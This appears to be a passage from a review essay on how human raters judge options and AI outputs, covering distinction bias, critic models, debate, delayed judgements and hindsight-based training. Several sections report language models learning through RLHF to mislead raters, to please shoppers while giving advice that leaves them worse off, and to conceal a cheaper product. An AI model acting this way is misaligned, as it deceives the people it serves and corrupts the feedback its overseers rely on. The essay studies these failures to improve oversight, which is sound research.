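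Every employer knew that the average first-round score was 10. In separate presentation, an employer saw one man or one woman who had scored 9 or 10. In joint presentation, an employer saw a man and a woman, one of whom had scored 9 and the other 10. Bohnet and colleagues chose scores at or just below the average because they expected stereotypes to matter most in close decisions.

Harvard Kennedy School's *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, a summary of the study, reports that employers who saw one candidate chose men over equally qualified women for the number task, and preferred lower-scoring men to higher-scoring women. For the word task, they preferred women to equally qualified men. When employers saw candidates together, the gender gap disappeared and they favoured the higher scorer in both tasks.

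The second-round results support the employers who relied on first-round scores, because those scores strongly predicted second-round scores and gender did not. In the second round of the number task, men averaged 10.6 correct answers and women 10.0, a difference well within chance. Joint presentation therefore led employers to rely less on gender and more on a measure that predicted performance, which few of the other reversal experiments can show.

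The reason is less clear. Seeing two candidates may make employers think more carefully, but it also gives them more information, since a woman who scored 10 beside a man who scored 9 is evidence against the stereotype. Bohnet and colleagues note that both explanations predict the same result. Evaluability alone seems unlikely to explain the result, because even employers who saw one candidate knew the average score. One candidate in every pair scored higher, so the experiment does not show whether employers rely on gender when candidates' scores are tied.

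### Differences that matter only side by side

Comparing options can also lead people to give an attribute too much weight. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people usually choose between options side by side but then live with only one. Someone comparing houses of 3,000 and 4,000 square feet can easily see which is larger, but the owner of either house seldom thinks about the other. Distinction bias is the tendency of people comparing options to overestimate how much the difference will matter to someone who experiences only one.

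A person who sees only one option can usually tell good from bad but not good from slightly better, as with the step in the exam ratings. Hsee and Zhang therefore expected the bias to make people exaggerate differences of degree, such as a larger or smaller gain, but not differences between something good and something bad.

In one experiment, 249 students imagined that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group compared four possible sales figures and predicted how happy they would be with each, on a scale from 1 to 9. Four other groups each considered only one of the figures.

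| Copies sold | Happiness, joint presentation | Happiness, separate presentation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the figures expected 240 sales to make them 5.2 points happier than 80 sales, but the difference between the groups that saw only one figure was 0.7 points. The difference between no sales and 80 sales was smaller among students who compared the figures (1.7 points) than between the groups that saw only one (5.0 points).

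Part of this gap may come from how people use rating scales. Students who see four outcomes have a reason to spread their answers out, while students who see one may give a 7 to any success. The poem-book experiment also involved no real sales. In a second experiment, some students read lists of pleasant or unpleasant words and then rated their mood. Students who compared the lists predicted a mood rating of 3.3 after 25 unpleasant words and 4.0 after 10. Those who read the words gave 4.6 after either list. Another group was told about only one list, and their predictions resembled the readers' ratings. This suggests that comparing the lists caused the error, rather than predicting in general.

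In 2021, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments (*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*). They reproduced the poem-book result, but the *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications classifies the overall outcome as mixed.

Hsee and Zhang also tested whether the bias leads to bad choices. Students in China could write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or write about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Among those who chose for themselves, 65% took the failure and the larger chocolate. So did 65% of those who chose for someone else, even though they were told to make that person as happy as possible.

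Other students received one combination without knowing about the alternative. On a scale from −4 to 4, those who wrote about a success rated the experience at 2.4 on average, and those who wrote about a failure rated it at −0.7. The size of the chocolate made no detectable difference to how much they enjoyed it. Students who chose their own combination showed the same pattern, with ratings of 2.6 for the success and 0.1 for the failure, although self-selection may have affected this comparison.

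Overestimating the larger chocolate may not fully explain the choices. Students who chose for themselves expected to feel 3.1 points better about recalling a success than a failure, but only 1.3 points better about eating the larger chocolate than the smaller one. If the two feelings simply add up, their predictions favoured the success with the smaller chocolate. In reply to a similar objection, Hsee and Zhang report that 66% of another group of 33 students predicted that other people would be happier with the failure and the larger chocolate, which helps to explain the choices made for others.

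People choosing for themselves may also take the larger reward because it seems sensible. Hsee and Zhang describe an earlier experiment in which most participants would choose a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a small one shaped like a heart, although most expected to enjoy the small one more. Choosing against one's own prediction is a different mistake from distinction bias.

### Matching the presentation to the use

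Hsee suggested in 1998 that whether to show options together or separately depends on the aim of the evaluation. A novelist who has written two versions of a book might ask a critic to read both and pick one. Even a critic with exactly the readers' tastes could pick the version readers would enjoy less, because each reader will see only one. Hsee recommends joint presentation for finding the version of higher objective quality, but separate presentation may better predict how people will experience a product they use on its own.

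Hsee and Zhang therefore advise people choosing something to experience to evaluate the options in the way they will use them. They give the example of a man who compared two sets of loudspeakers in a shop. He bought the ugly pair because it sounded slightly better, but soon moved it to the basement because he could not stand how it looked. They suggest that the salesperson should have put the two sets in different rooms, asked him to write down his impression of one, and had him go for a cup of tea before showing him the other. They did not test this procedure.

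The same rule can favour comparing options. Someone buying a dress for a party where guests will compare outfits should look at several dresses together. An admissions officer should also compare applicants when the aim is to find those with the greatest academic potential rather than to enjoy their company.

Whether raters see options together or one at a time matters less when they know the scale well. Hsee and Zhang repeated the poem-book experiment with a professor's grades from A to D in place of sales, and the ratings were nearly the same in joint and separate presentation. Students could judge a grade such as a B without seeing another for comparison.

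Judging options by how happy people are with each one when they see it alone biases the comparison towards separate presentation. The chocolate experiment partly avoids this problem because the students actually did the tasks. But their ratings cannot measure benefits that people do not notice, such as the greater safety of a car or the greater accuracy of a reference book.

### Pairs and scores in AI feedback

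Most reward models are trained on comparisons between replies shown together, whereas a user who gives one reply a star rating is closer to judging it separately. The experiments above tested students' judgements of goods, people and experiences, so they support predictions about ratings of AI outputs but are not direct evidence. They are a weaker basis for predicting how language models act as judges, because a model may be familiar with relevant scales that the students did not know.

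The hypothesis predicts that pairs will help when a rater can see a property but cannot tell how good it is. A programmer may not know whether a program that takes two seconds to run is slow until another does the same job in half a second. Pairs should help less when the property is hidden. Hsee's students could read the number of entries or the distortion figure, but the imaginary television shopper could not see the specifications. If two chatbots both falsely promise 8K resolution, the shopper cannot tell from comparing their answers that both are wrong. If only one makes the promise, the shopper may notice the disagreement but still find the false answer more attractive.

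Comparison could also increase the influence of length and style. A rater may not notice that an answer is 300 words long until a 150-word answer appears beside it. The difference in length is then easy to judge, whether or not the extra words are useful. Distinction bias suggests that slight differences in tone or formatting could count for more with a rater who sees both answers than with a user who reads only one. Since seeing both answers may also expose a factual contradiction, the same pair could make raters better at judging accuracy but more swayed by length and style.

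Comparing pairs also requires more reading per judgement. Scoring four answers separately means reading each one once. Comparing every pair takes six judgements, which means 12 readings if the rater rereads both answers each time. Raters can reduce this by ranking all four in one sitting or comparing only some of the pairs, but each choice still records only the order of the answers.

Recording only which answer raters prefer loses information about how good each answer is, which can be a serious problem. Suppose one pair of answers deserves reward scores of 9 and 7, and another pair deserves 3 and 1. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 88% of raters will prefer the better answer in each pair, because the difference is 2 in both. A developer who saw only the raters' choices could not tell that both answers in the second pair were poor, or that the system should have declined to answer.

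Developers can show answers together and still collect a score for each. Hsee's students priced each dictionary even when they saw both. But the prices depended on what else the students saw. Dictionary A's average price was $24 when it was shown alone and $19 when it was shown beside Dictionary B, so scores from different pairs may not be comparable.

The CD-player experiment suggests a method that takes less work: showing one answer at a time and telling the rater what good and bad answers look like. Raters who have already scored many answers may also have learned the scale from experience. Hsee and colleagues describe joint and separate presentation as ends of a continuum, because people who see options one after another remember the earlier ones. A rater's score for the hundredth answer may therefore depend partly on the previous 99.

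## Experiments on giving raters more information, help and time

Seeing two answers side by side doesn't help a rater who lacks the facts to judge either one. Researchers have therefore tried giving raters the source material, written criticism, arguments for both sides or more time. Many of these experiments use tasks with a known right answer, so researchers can count how often raters are wrong with and without the help.

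### Error rates without help

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judged a language model's outputs before and after RLHF. In the question-answering task, 35 raters saw a question about a passage, two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to choose an answer, could read the passage while deciding, and earned twice as much if they chose correctly. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write their own tests and run the program.

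Readers without a time limit had already determined the correct answers to the questions. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgements on the same kind of task. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward stood in for human raters, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. In the table, arrows point from the value before RLHF to the value after it.

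| Task and reward | Rater error | Wrong outputs accepted | Raters whose error rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

The model's outputs were correct about as often after RLHF as before, but raters approved them more often. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. The 90% for programs means nine people out of ten, and that increase was barely statistically significant.

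Reduced effort by raters does not explain the rise. Raters working on the questions used their full three minutes on both the pre-RLHF and post-RLHF outputs. Raters working on the programs spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF outputs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious faults in the training. The question-answering model received only the first 480 or so tokens (word fragments) of passages that averaged about 5,000. A language model estimated that this was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received none of the passage, so it had no way of recognising the right answer. The programming set-up also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

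Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward. They used a newer model that could take in whole passages, had it reason before answering, and gave the reward model the passage too. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

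They did not repeat the human ratings or rerun the other two set-ups. Their findings undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce outputs like these, but the counts of rater error still show how well hurried people judged them. The figures from before RLHF are therefore the safer baseline, and even then hurried raters misjudged between 31% and 43% of what they saw.

### Access to the source and to tools

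In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) drew on the same collection of passages and questions as Wen and colleagues. People who saw only a question and two possible answers, without the passage, chose the right answer 60% of the time. Khan and colleagues cite an earlier result in which people with the text answered 89% of the hard questions correctly. On these figures, access to the source cuts the error rate from 40% to 11%.

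The comparison is rough because different people took part. Khan and colleagues also kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly, so they expect people with the text to score above 89% on those questions.

Yet the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment also had the passage, and even before RLHF they erred about as often as people who had never seen the story. The three-minute time limit is a likely reason, since a 5,000-token passage has roughly 3,700 words and would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In the terms of the partial-observability model, these raters had access to everything but observed only part of it. The time limit may not be the whole explanation, because the raters also saw the model's argument, which supported the wrong answer about half the time.

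*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested a way to help raters find the relevant lines when looking for flaws in summaries. The raters already had criticisms written by a model, and the aid highlighted quotations that supported each criticism and let raters jump to them. It saved a little under a minute per summary but did not change the number of flaws they found. Simply highlighting the longest run of words that a criticism shared with the text saved almost as much time.

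Being able to run a program is a more powerful tool, but a test exposes a fault only if the rater thinks of an input that triggers it. All of the programming raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run the code, so the results don't show how much worse they would have done without it. Even with this tool, the raters got almost a third of their judgements wrong at the start.

### Written criticism from a model

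Saunders and colleagues assume that checking an alleged fault is easier than finding one, and they tested whether a language model's criticisms help people find flaws in summaries. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote others. In a third group, the writer had deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to spot and recorded what it was. Raters had no time limit. Half the time they worked alone, and half the time they saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

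Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with help. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The help added almost no time. In a related trial, raters spent an average of 6.27 minutes per summary without help and 6.26 minutes with eight criticisms, although they wrote down more flaws with the criticisms. With four criticisms they spent 5.82 minutes, but the gain in flaws found was little more than half as large.

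Some of the extra criticisms were wrong. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided raters' criticisms valid, and 71% of the aided raters'. Because aided raters made more criticisms, the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Criticism also lowered the average rating of the model's own summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These summaries had no planted flaws and no answer key, so nobody can say which average was closer to their actual value. An equal drop for every summary would not affect a reward model.

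Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tested the same idea on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out faults in programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into some of the programs, and other contractors from the same pool reviewed them. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. McAleese and colleagues think this happened mainly because the human reviews were brief, then because the reviewers didn't know some software libraries well enough, and then because the bugs were difficult.

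They also let contractors start from CriticGPT's draft review of programs in which an earlier rater had found a naturally occurring bug. The aided reviews covered the serious problems more completely than the unaided ones, and other contractors preferred them 60% of the time. But the aided reviews also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints, although contractors deleted many of CriticGPT's comments and so raised fewer false alarms than it did alone.

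Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues could adjust CriticGPT to catch more bugs or to raise fewer false alarms, but they don't know which balance produces the best training data. To find out, they would have to collect a full set of ratings at each setting and train a model on each set, which they considered too expensive. They also warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones. If a critic always flags the same harmless habit, raters who trust it will share that bias.

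CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training examples, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors re-examined the example with its critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" examples without a critique, the figure was 6%. Part of the difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only examples where CriticGPT reported a problem. Some contractors may also have lowered a rating unduly because of the critique, and these examples had no answer key to check against.

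### Criticism and the choice between two answers

The experiments on finding flaws leave open whether criticism helps raters choose better between two answers, the kind of judgement RLHF most often uses. Both teams tested this, with disappointing results.

Saunders and colleagues first tried to help raters compare summaries, and measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five unaided people. Individual raters were more accurate when they had criticisms written by people. Criticisms written by the model made them faster, but any gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. The team gave up on comparisons because detecting an effect required far more data.

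McAleese and colleagues measured raters' accuracy more reliably, using pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems in which one solution passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that worked and could not run the code. Giving them critiques of both solutions made no significant difference to their accuracy.

The researchers suspect that the critic was outmatched, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working solution to such hard problems, while the critic had one attempt at each critique and could not spot the bugs that remained. They used an early version of the critic, and today's models are far stronger, so the result may not hold for a new critic, although the programs that raters have to judge have also become more complex. A critic helps only if it can find faults that the rater misses, and its advantage in one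 task is weak evidence that it will have one in another.

### Opposing arguments

A rater who can't tell whether a criticism is right may do better after hearing the reply. Khan and colleagues tested this with raters who judged answers to questions about a story they had not read. In debate, two copies of a language model that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the rater did not know whether it was right. Each transcript had a limit of 900 words. Software compared every quotation with the story and marked whether it was genuine.

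Raters without help were wrong 40% of the time, those with a single adviser 22%, and those who read a debate 12%. People who had the story itself were wrong 11% of the time, close to the rate for those who read a debate, though a debate is much shorter. Letting raters question the debaters between rounds made no difference to their accuracy.

Raters in debates also had a better sense of when they might be wrong. They stated their confidence in each answer, and when Khan and colleagues discarded every judgement below 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and the error rate fell to 6%. A developer could collect ratings this way, but would have no rating for the hardest third of the questions.

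A single adviser helped on average but introduced new mistakes. Most errors occurred when the adviser argued for the wrong answer, and raters typically failed to draw out the quotations that would have exposed it. A further experiment, with language models as judges, suggests that this problem gets worse as advisers become more persuasive. When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several arguments, judges became less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate with a debate. Greater persuasiveness helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer than when they argued for the wrong one. These results are relevant to RLHF because it also selects for outputs that raters approve of.

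The success of debate depended on the checked quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a rater who had not read the original couldn't tell. The language-model judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, but they were more accurate with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. So some of the benefit of debate comes from access to the source, with two opponents picking out the relevant lines. It is less clear what could replace quotations in a dispute that no single document can settle.

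Khan and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, published in 2022 by Parrish and others, in which one or two turns of debate between people did not help readers with hard questions. Better debaters may explain why the later results differed. The remaining errors fit that explanation, because when raters chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, often by picking poor quotations.

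Khan and colleagues also screened their human judges, training 30 people and keeping 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. The judges made 6,476 judgements in more than a thousand hours, an average of over nine minutes each. That is about three times as long as raters had for each question in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

### Longer time limits

None of these experiments gave some raters more time than others on the same task, so the effect of a longer limit can only be inferred by comparing experiments. The limit clearly mattered for the raters who had three minutes for a passage that takes 15 minutes to read. They used all three minutes and made errors far more often than people who could read the whole text.

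Removing the time limit does not make raters thorough. Saunders and colleagues set no limit and told raters to take long enough to cover every possible criticism in at least 90% of cases. Raters stopped after about six minutes on average and, without help, missed 73% of the planted flaws. McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent 50 minutes on each program and still caught fewer bugs than a model did.

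People stop checking when they believe they have finished, even if they have missed a flaw. More time should therefore help raters who know what they still have to do, such as read the rest of a passage. It should help less when a programmer doesn't know that a certain library function is unsafe, and one accurate comment may help that programmer more than another hour would.

### People informed about their own choices

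In all these tasks, the right answer was the same for every rater. When patients choose between treatments, the best option may depend on what they care about, so information has to both correct their beliefs about the treatments and help them find the one that suits their values.

Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options with their likely benefits and harms, and often ask patients what matters most to them. The 2024 edition of a review by Stacey and colleagues for Cochrane, which pools the results of medical trials, covered 209 trials of these aids. Patients who used one scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than those who received usual care. They were also about 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. Consultations took about a minute and a half longer when doctor and patient used the aid together.

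The knowledge result resembles those of the experiments above because a test has right answers. The match between patients' values and their choices is a less exact measure, because trials assess it in different ways and rely on what patients report about their own values. Some trials also count a choice as a match only if the patient knows enough about the options, so an aid can raise the score just by teaching facts. The result still concerns what patients chose, not only what they knew.

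Encouraging people to think harder about a choice, without telling them anything new, can widen the gap between perceived and actual value. In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a well-known painting or a humorous poster. Before choosing, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. They picked the humorous posters more often than the other students did, and were less satisfied with their choice when the researchers telephoned a few weeks later.

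Wilson and colleagues propose that people asked for reasons come up with ones that are easy to put into words, then adjust their preferences to fit. For example, a joke may be easier to praise than a painting. The study measured value by the students' later satisfaction, which is a suitable measure for a choice of poster.

The poster study is evidence against asking people for reasons in matters of taste. It doesn't contradict the studies of decision aids, which supply facts that patients lack. Still, a developer who gives raters more information can easily end up asking them for reasons too. McAleese and colleagues, for example, had contractors explain their ratings in writing so that others could check the quality of their work. An explanation of why a program fails can be tested against the program. But asking raters to explain why one poem is better than another might change which poem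 they prefer, though Wilson and colleagues tested only posters.

### Errors that information removes and errors it leaves

Information helps most when raters make a mistake because they don't know something, and when checking the information takes less effort than finding it themselves. A genuine quotation from a story shows what a character did, and a comment that points to a faulty line saves a programmer from searching the whole file. Information can also reduce noise. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a known bug to judge them against.

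Help does little to reveal faults that the helper also misses, such as the bugs in the contest solutions. If raters can't verify the help, they may go from missing a real fault to accepting an imaginary one.

Raters can also have the relevant facts but weigh them badly. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate answers from several chatbots in three rounds, using detailed criteria. Evaluators often confused one criterion with another, for example correctness with relevance or consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and let well-written errors pass. The tasks and the rating forms changed together from round to round, so the study can't show whether the tasks or the forms caused the decline. It does suggest that giving raters more to read can make them rely more on how an answer sounds.

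Information also doesn't make a rater impartial. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into programs, so the contractors knew exactly what was wrong with each one. When they then rated several critiques of a program, including their own description of the bug, they typically scored their own description higher than independent raters did.

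## Experiments that delay the rating or reveal the outcome first

A rater who waits a week before judging advice may or may not learn in the meantime whether it worked. Memory researchers have studied the effect of waiting without learning the outcome, by asking people at different times to predict what they will remember. Liang and colleagues told shoppers within minutes whether a purchase met their needs, to study the effect of learning the outcome with almost no delay.

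### Predictions made after a delay

In 1991, the psychologists Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky had people study pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "tree", and judge how likely they were to recall the second word when later shown the first. Psychologists call this prediction a judgement of learning. People made some judgements within seconds of studying a pair and others after a short delay. The delayed judgements matched the results of the memory test much better.

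*Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*, a 2025 review, separates two kinds of accuracy. Calibration is how close predictions come to actual performance, so a student who expects to remember 70% of the material and remembers 80% is underconfident by 10 percentage points. Resolution is whether people give higher predictions to the items they will remember than to those they will forget. Research on delay mostly concerns resolution, which is also the kind that matters when ratings are used only to rank options.

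Resolution is usually measured with gamma, which compares each word a person later recalled with each word they forgot, leaving out comparisons where the two predictions were equal. A comparison is correct if the recalled word had the higher prediction, and gamma is the share of correct comparisons minus the share of wrong ones. Guessing gives a gamma of about 0, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In a close repeat of the 1991 experiment with 40 students, gamma averaged 0.36 for immediate judgements (68% of comparisons correct) and 0.76 for delayed ones (88% correct).

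Rhodes and Tauber (2011) conducted a meta-analysis of 112 such comparisons and found that delaying judgements improved accuracy by an average of 0.93 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average person making delayed judgements does better than about 82% of people making immediate ones.

Waiting alone doesn't make judgements more accurate. *Measuring Memory and Metamemory* describes an experiment that varied both when people made their judgements and what they saw at the time. Delayed judgements were far more accurate than the rest when people saw only the first word of each pair. When they saw both words after the same delay, the answer was in front of them, so they had nothing to test. Most participants in Nelson and Dunlosky's experiment said that they had silently tried to recall the missing word. Whether that attempt succeeds is informative after a delay, but it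 reveals little a few seconds after studying a pair, when almost anyone can recall it.

Spellman and Bjork (1992) offered a less flattering explanation in *When Predictions Create Reality*, which is that the judgement partly causes the result it predicts. Recalling a word strengthens the memory of it, so a word that someone recalls during the judgement gets a high prediction and some useful practice, while a word they can't recall gets a low prediction and no practice.

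The experiment with 40 students also tested this objection. Half of the pairs reappeared in full for two seconds right after the judgement, which gave the students practice on the words they had failed to recall. For those pairs, gamma was 0.53 for delayed judgements and 0.43 for immediate ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Rhodes and Tauber, however, concluded that the pooled results fit better with the view that delay gives people better evidence about their memory. Both explanations attribute the greater accuracy of delayed judgements to the silent attempt at recall.

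Asking people to rate advice could similarly change the outcome that the researcher wants to measure. A shopper surveyed a week after buying a television may look up its resolution to answer, and then return the set.

A chatbot's answer is more like a passage of text than a pair of words, and the benefit of delay is hard to find with texts. In *Predicting performance on text*, Maki (1998) had 96 students read six short passages each and predict how well they would answer multiple-choice questions about them. When the test came after all six passages, immediate and delayed predictions were equally poor, and neither was reliably better than guessing. Students who made delayed predictions had only a title and a one-sentence description to remind them of each passage, and Maki suggests that these may not have brought back the parts the questions covered. Answering the questions gave students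 information that waiting had not, and students in every group could then judge better than chance how well they had done.

Telling readers to test themselves doesn't reliably help either. In *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*, readers who spent about 20 seconds silently recalling each text before a delayed judgement had an average gamma of 0.21, compared with 0.16 for readers not told to do this, a difference that could also have been due to chance. People can tell whether they remember a word by trying to recall it, but they can remember the gist of a text without knowing whether they have understood it.

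Even with words, the result depends on what information people have when they make their judgements. In *When Memory and Metamemory Align*, Hughes and Thomas (2022) had students learn word pairs in one of three ways and make their judgements 48 hours later. Judgements were more accurate when the students could still recall more of the words. In *Metamemory Cues and Monitoring Accuracy*, Kelemen (2000) found no advantage for delay in a first experiment on lists of related items.

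Delay also reduces the influence of appearances without eliminating it. People expect to remember words in large print better than words in small print, although print size makes almost no difference to memory. *Do delayed judgements of learning reduce metamemory illusions?*, a 2018 meta-analysis of 28 experiments, found that print size still influenced delayed judgements, but less than immediate ones. Taking the memory test usually doesn't correct such mistakes, according to research reviewed in *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*.

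The participants were all predicting their own memory, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about ratings of advice. They suggest that a later rating improves when the delay leads the rater to test something. A programmer who tries to use a function the next morning without rereading the chatbot's explanation will find out how much of the explanation was usable. A programmer who rereads the explanation before rating it is more like the participants who saw both words.

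### Training on simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues want raters to learn how advice turned out before they judge it. Real outcomes can be slow to appear, and exposing people to the results of bad advice may be unethical, so their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), uses a language model to simulate the outcomes. They first released the work in 2025 and published it in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. They tested the method on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses.

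1. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays a customer with one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. It talks to a smaller chatbot, which can see the price and eight features of each of three products.
2. The simulated customer thinks over the conversation and buys one of the products or none.
3. A world model, which is usually Llama-3.1-70B again, simulates the result. With partial hindsight, the customer learns whether the product they bought meets the requirement.
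4. After dealing with the chatbots of two stores, the customer picks the store that gave the more satisfactory service.
5. The chatbot learns from 10,000 of these choices.

For ordinary RLHF, Liang and colleagues left out the simulated result and had the customer choose between the stores based on the conversations. They trained some chatbots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a reward model, and others with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Ratings and actual value are both on the scale from −1 to 1.

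| Training | Feedback | Average rating | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The lowest possible score is −1, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something that failed their requirement. They gave the chatbot almost five stars on average and would have been better off buying nothing. With partial hindsight, the average score rose to 0.18, only slightly better than buying nothing. But some shops stock no suitable product, so even a perfect adviser could not average 1.

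Under PPO, the gap between rating and actual value shrank from 1.68 to 0.23. Most of that reduction (0.89) came from better advice, and the rest (0.56) came from lower ratings.

Having Llama-2-7B simulate its own outcomes tests the theory behind the method. It is a less accurate simulator than the larger model, yet actual value fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. A more capable chatbot might exploit its simulator's mistakes better, but these experiments could not show whether it would.

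Immediate feedback did more damage under PPO than under DPO. This may be because PPO lets the chatbot try new replies and favour those that score well, so it can learn ways to please the customer that are missing from the recorded conversations used in DPO.

Liang and colleagues also tested the general truthfulness of their chatbots after training them only on shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up statements, Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 on question answering before this training, 0.50 after ordinary RLHF and 0.58 after RLHS. On TrustLLM's tests for made-up content, its average was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS. RLHS clearly raised the TrustLLM average, while on HaluEval it mostly avoided the drop that came with immediate feedback.

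With partial hindsight, raters learn how their own purchase turned out but not what the alternatives offered, so a chatbot can still benefit from hiding information about other products. One chatbot trained with RLHS didn't mention a cheaper dishwasher with adjustable racks. Lying about the racks would have lowered its ratings, but its customers never learned the other machine's price. Liang and colleagues say that partial hindsight might still encourage chatbots to conceal prices. Oracle hindsight, which also covers the other products, brought ratings and actual value together in the simulations too, but few raters outside a simulation could know that much.

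### People's ratings before and after the news

The simulated customers can't show how real people respond to an outcome, so Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for research participants. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained on partial hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, so the results can't be compared directly with those in the table above.

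Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot from one to five stars, then rated it again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants who hadn't bought anything received no new information between the two ratings. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Chatbot's training | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | Actual value | Regret rate |
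|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so a company that relied on those alone would have seen little difference between the two chatbots. The chatbot whose customers were better off scored more than a star higher in the hindsight ratings. People who used the other chatbot wanted to undo their purchases nearly three times as often.

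The hindsight ratings were close to actual value. On the scale from −1 to 1, the first chatbot's initial 3.74 stars become 0.37, which is 0.53 above its advice's actual value of −0.16. After raters learned the outcome, its rating fell to 2.65 stars, or −0.18. For the chatbot trained on hindsight, both ratings were within 0.1 of actual value, and learning the outcome made little difference.

Among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, those who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have received better advice, a correlation well beyond chance. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the other chatbot. Shoppers could apparently tell better advice from worse, at least roughly, when the chatbot was mostly honest, but their ratings stopped being informative when it had learned to please them, which is when a developer would most need the information.

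There are several reasons not to expect such close agreement elsewhere. Actual value in this study depends mainly on whether the product meets the requirement, and buyers learned this before rating again, so anyone who took the information seriously would give a rating closer to actual value. The study shows that people do take it seriously, but most real outcomes reveal only part of an option's value. For example, a patient can learn that a headache has gone without learning what the tablets did to their stomach. The researchers also assigned the requirement to the participants, who spent no money and took no television home.

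The immediate rating always came first. Someone who has just given four stars may hesitate to contradict themselves with a one, or may think a different answer is expected the second time. Repetition alone can't explain the result, because both groups rated twice and only one group's ratings fell. But a group that gave only a hindsight rating would have shown whether the first rating affected the second. The people who bought nothing are not a good substitute for that group, because they chose not to buy, perhaps often on the chatbot's advice.

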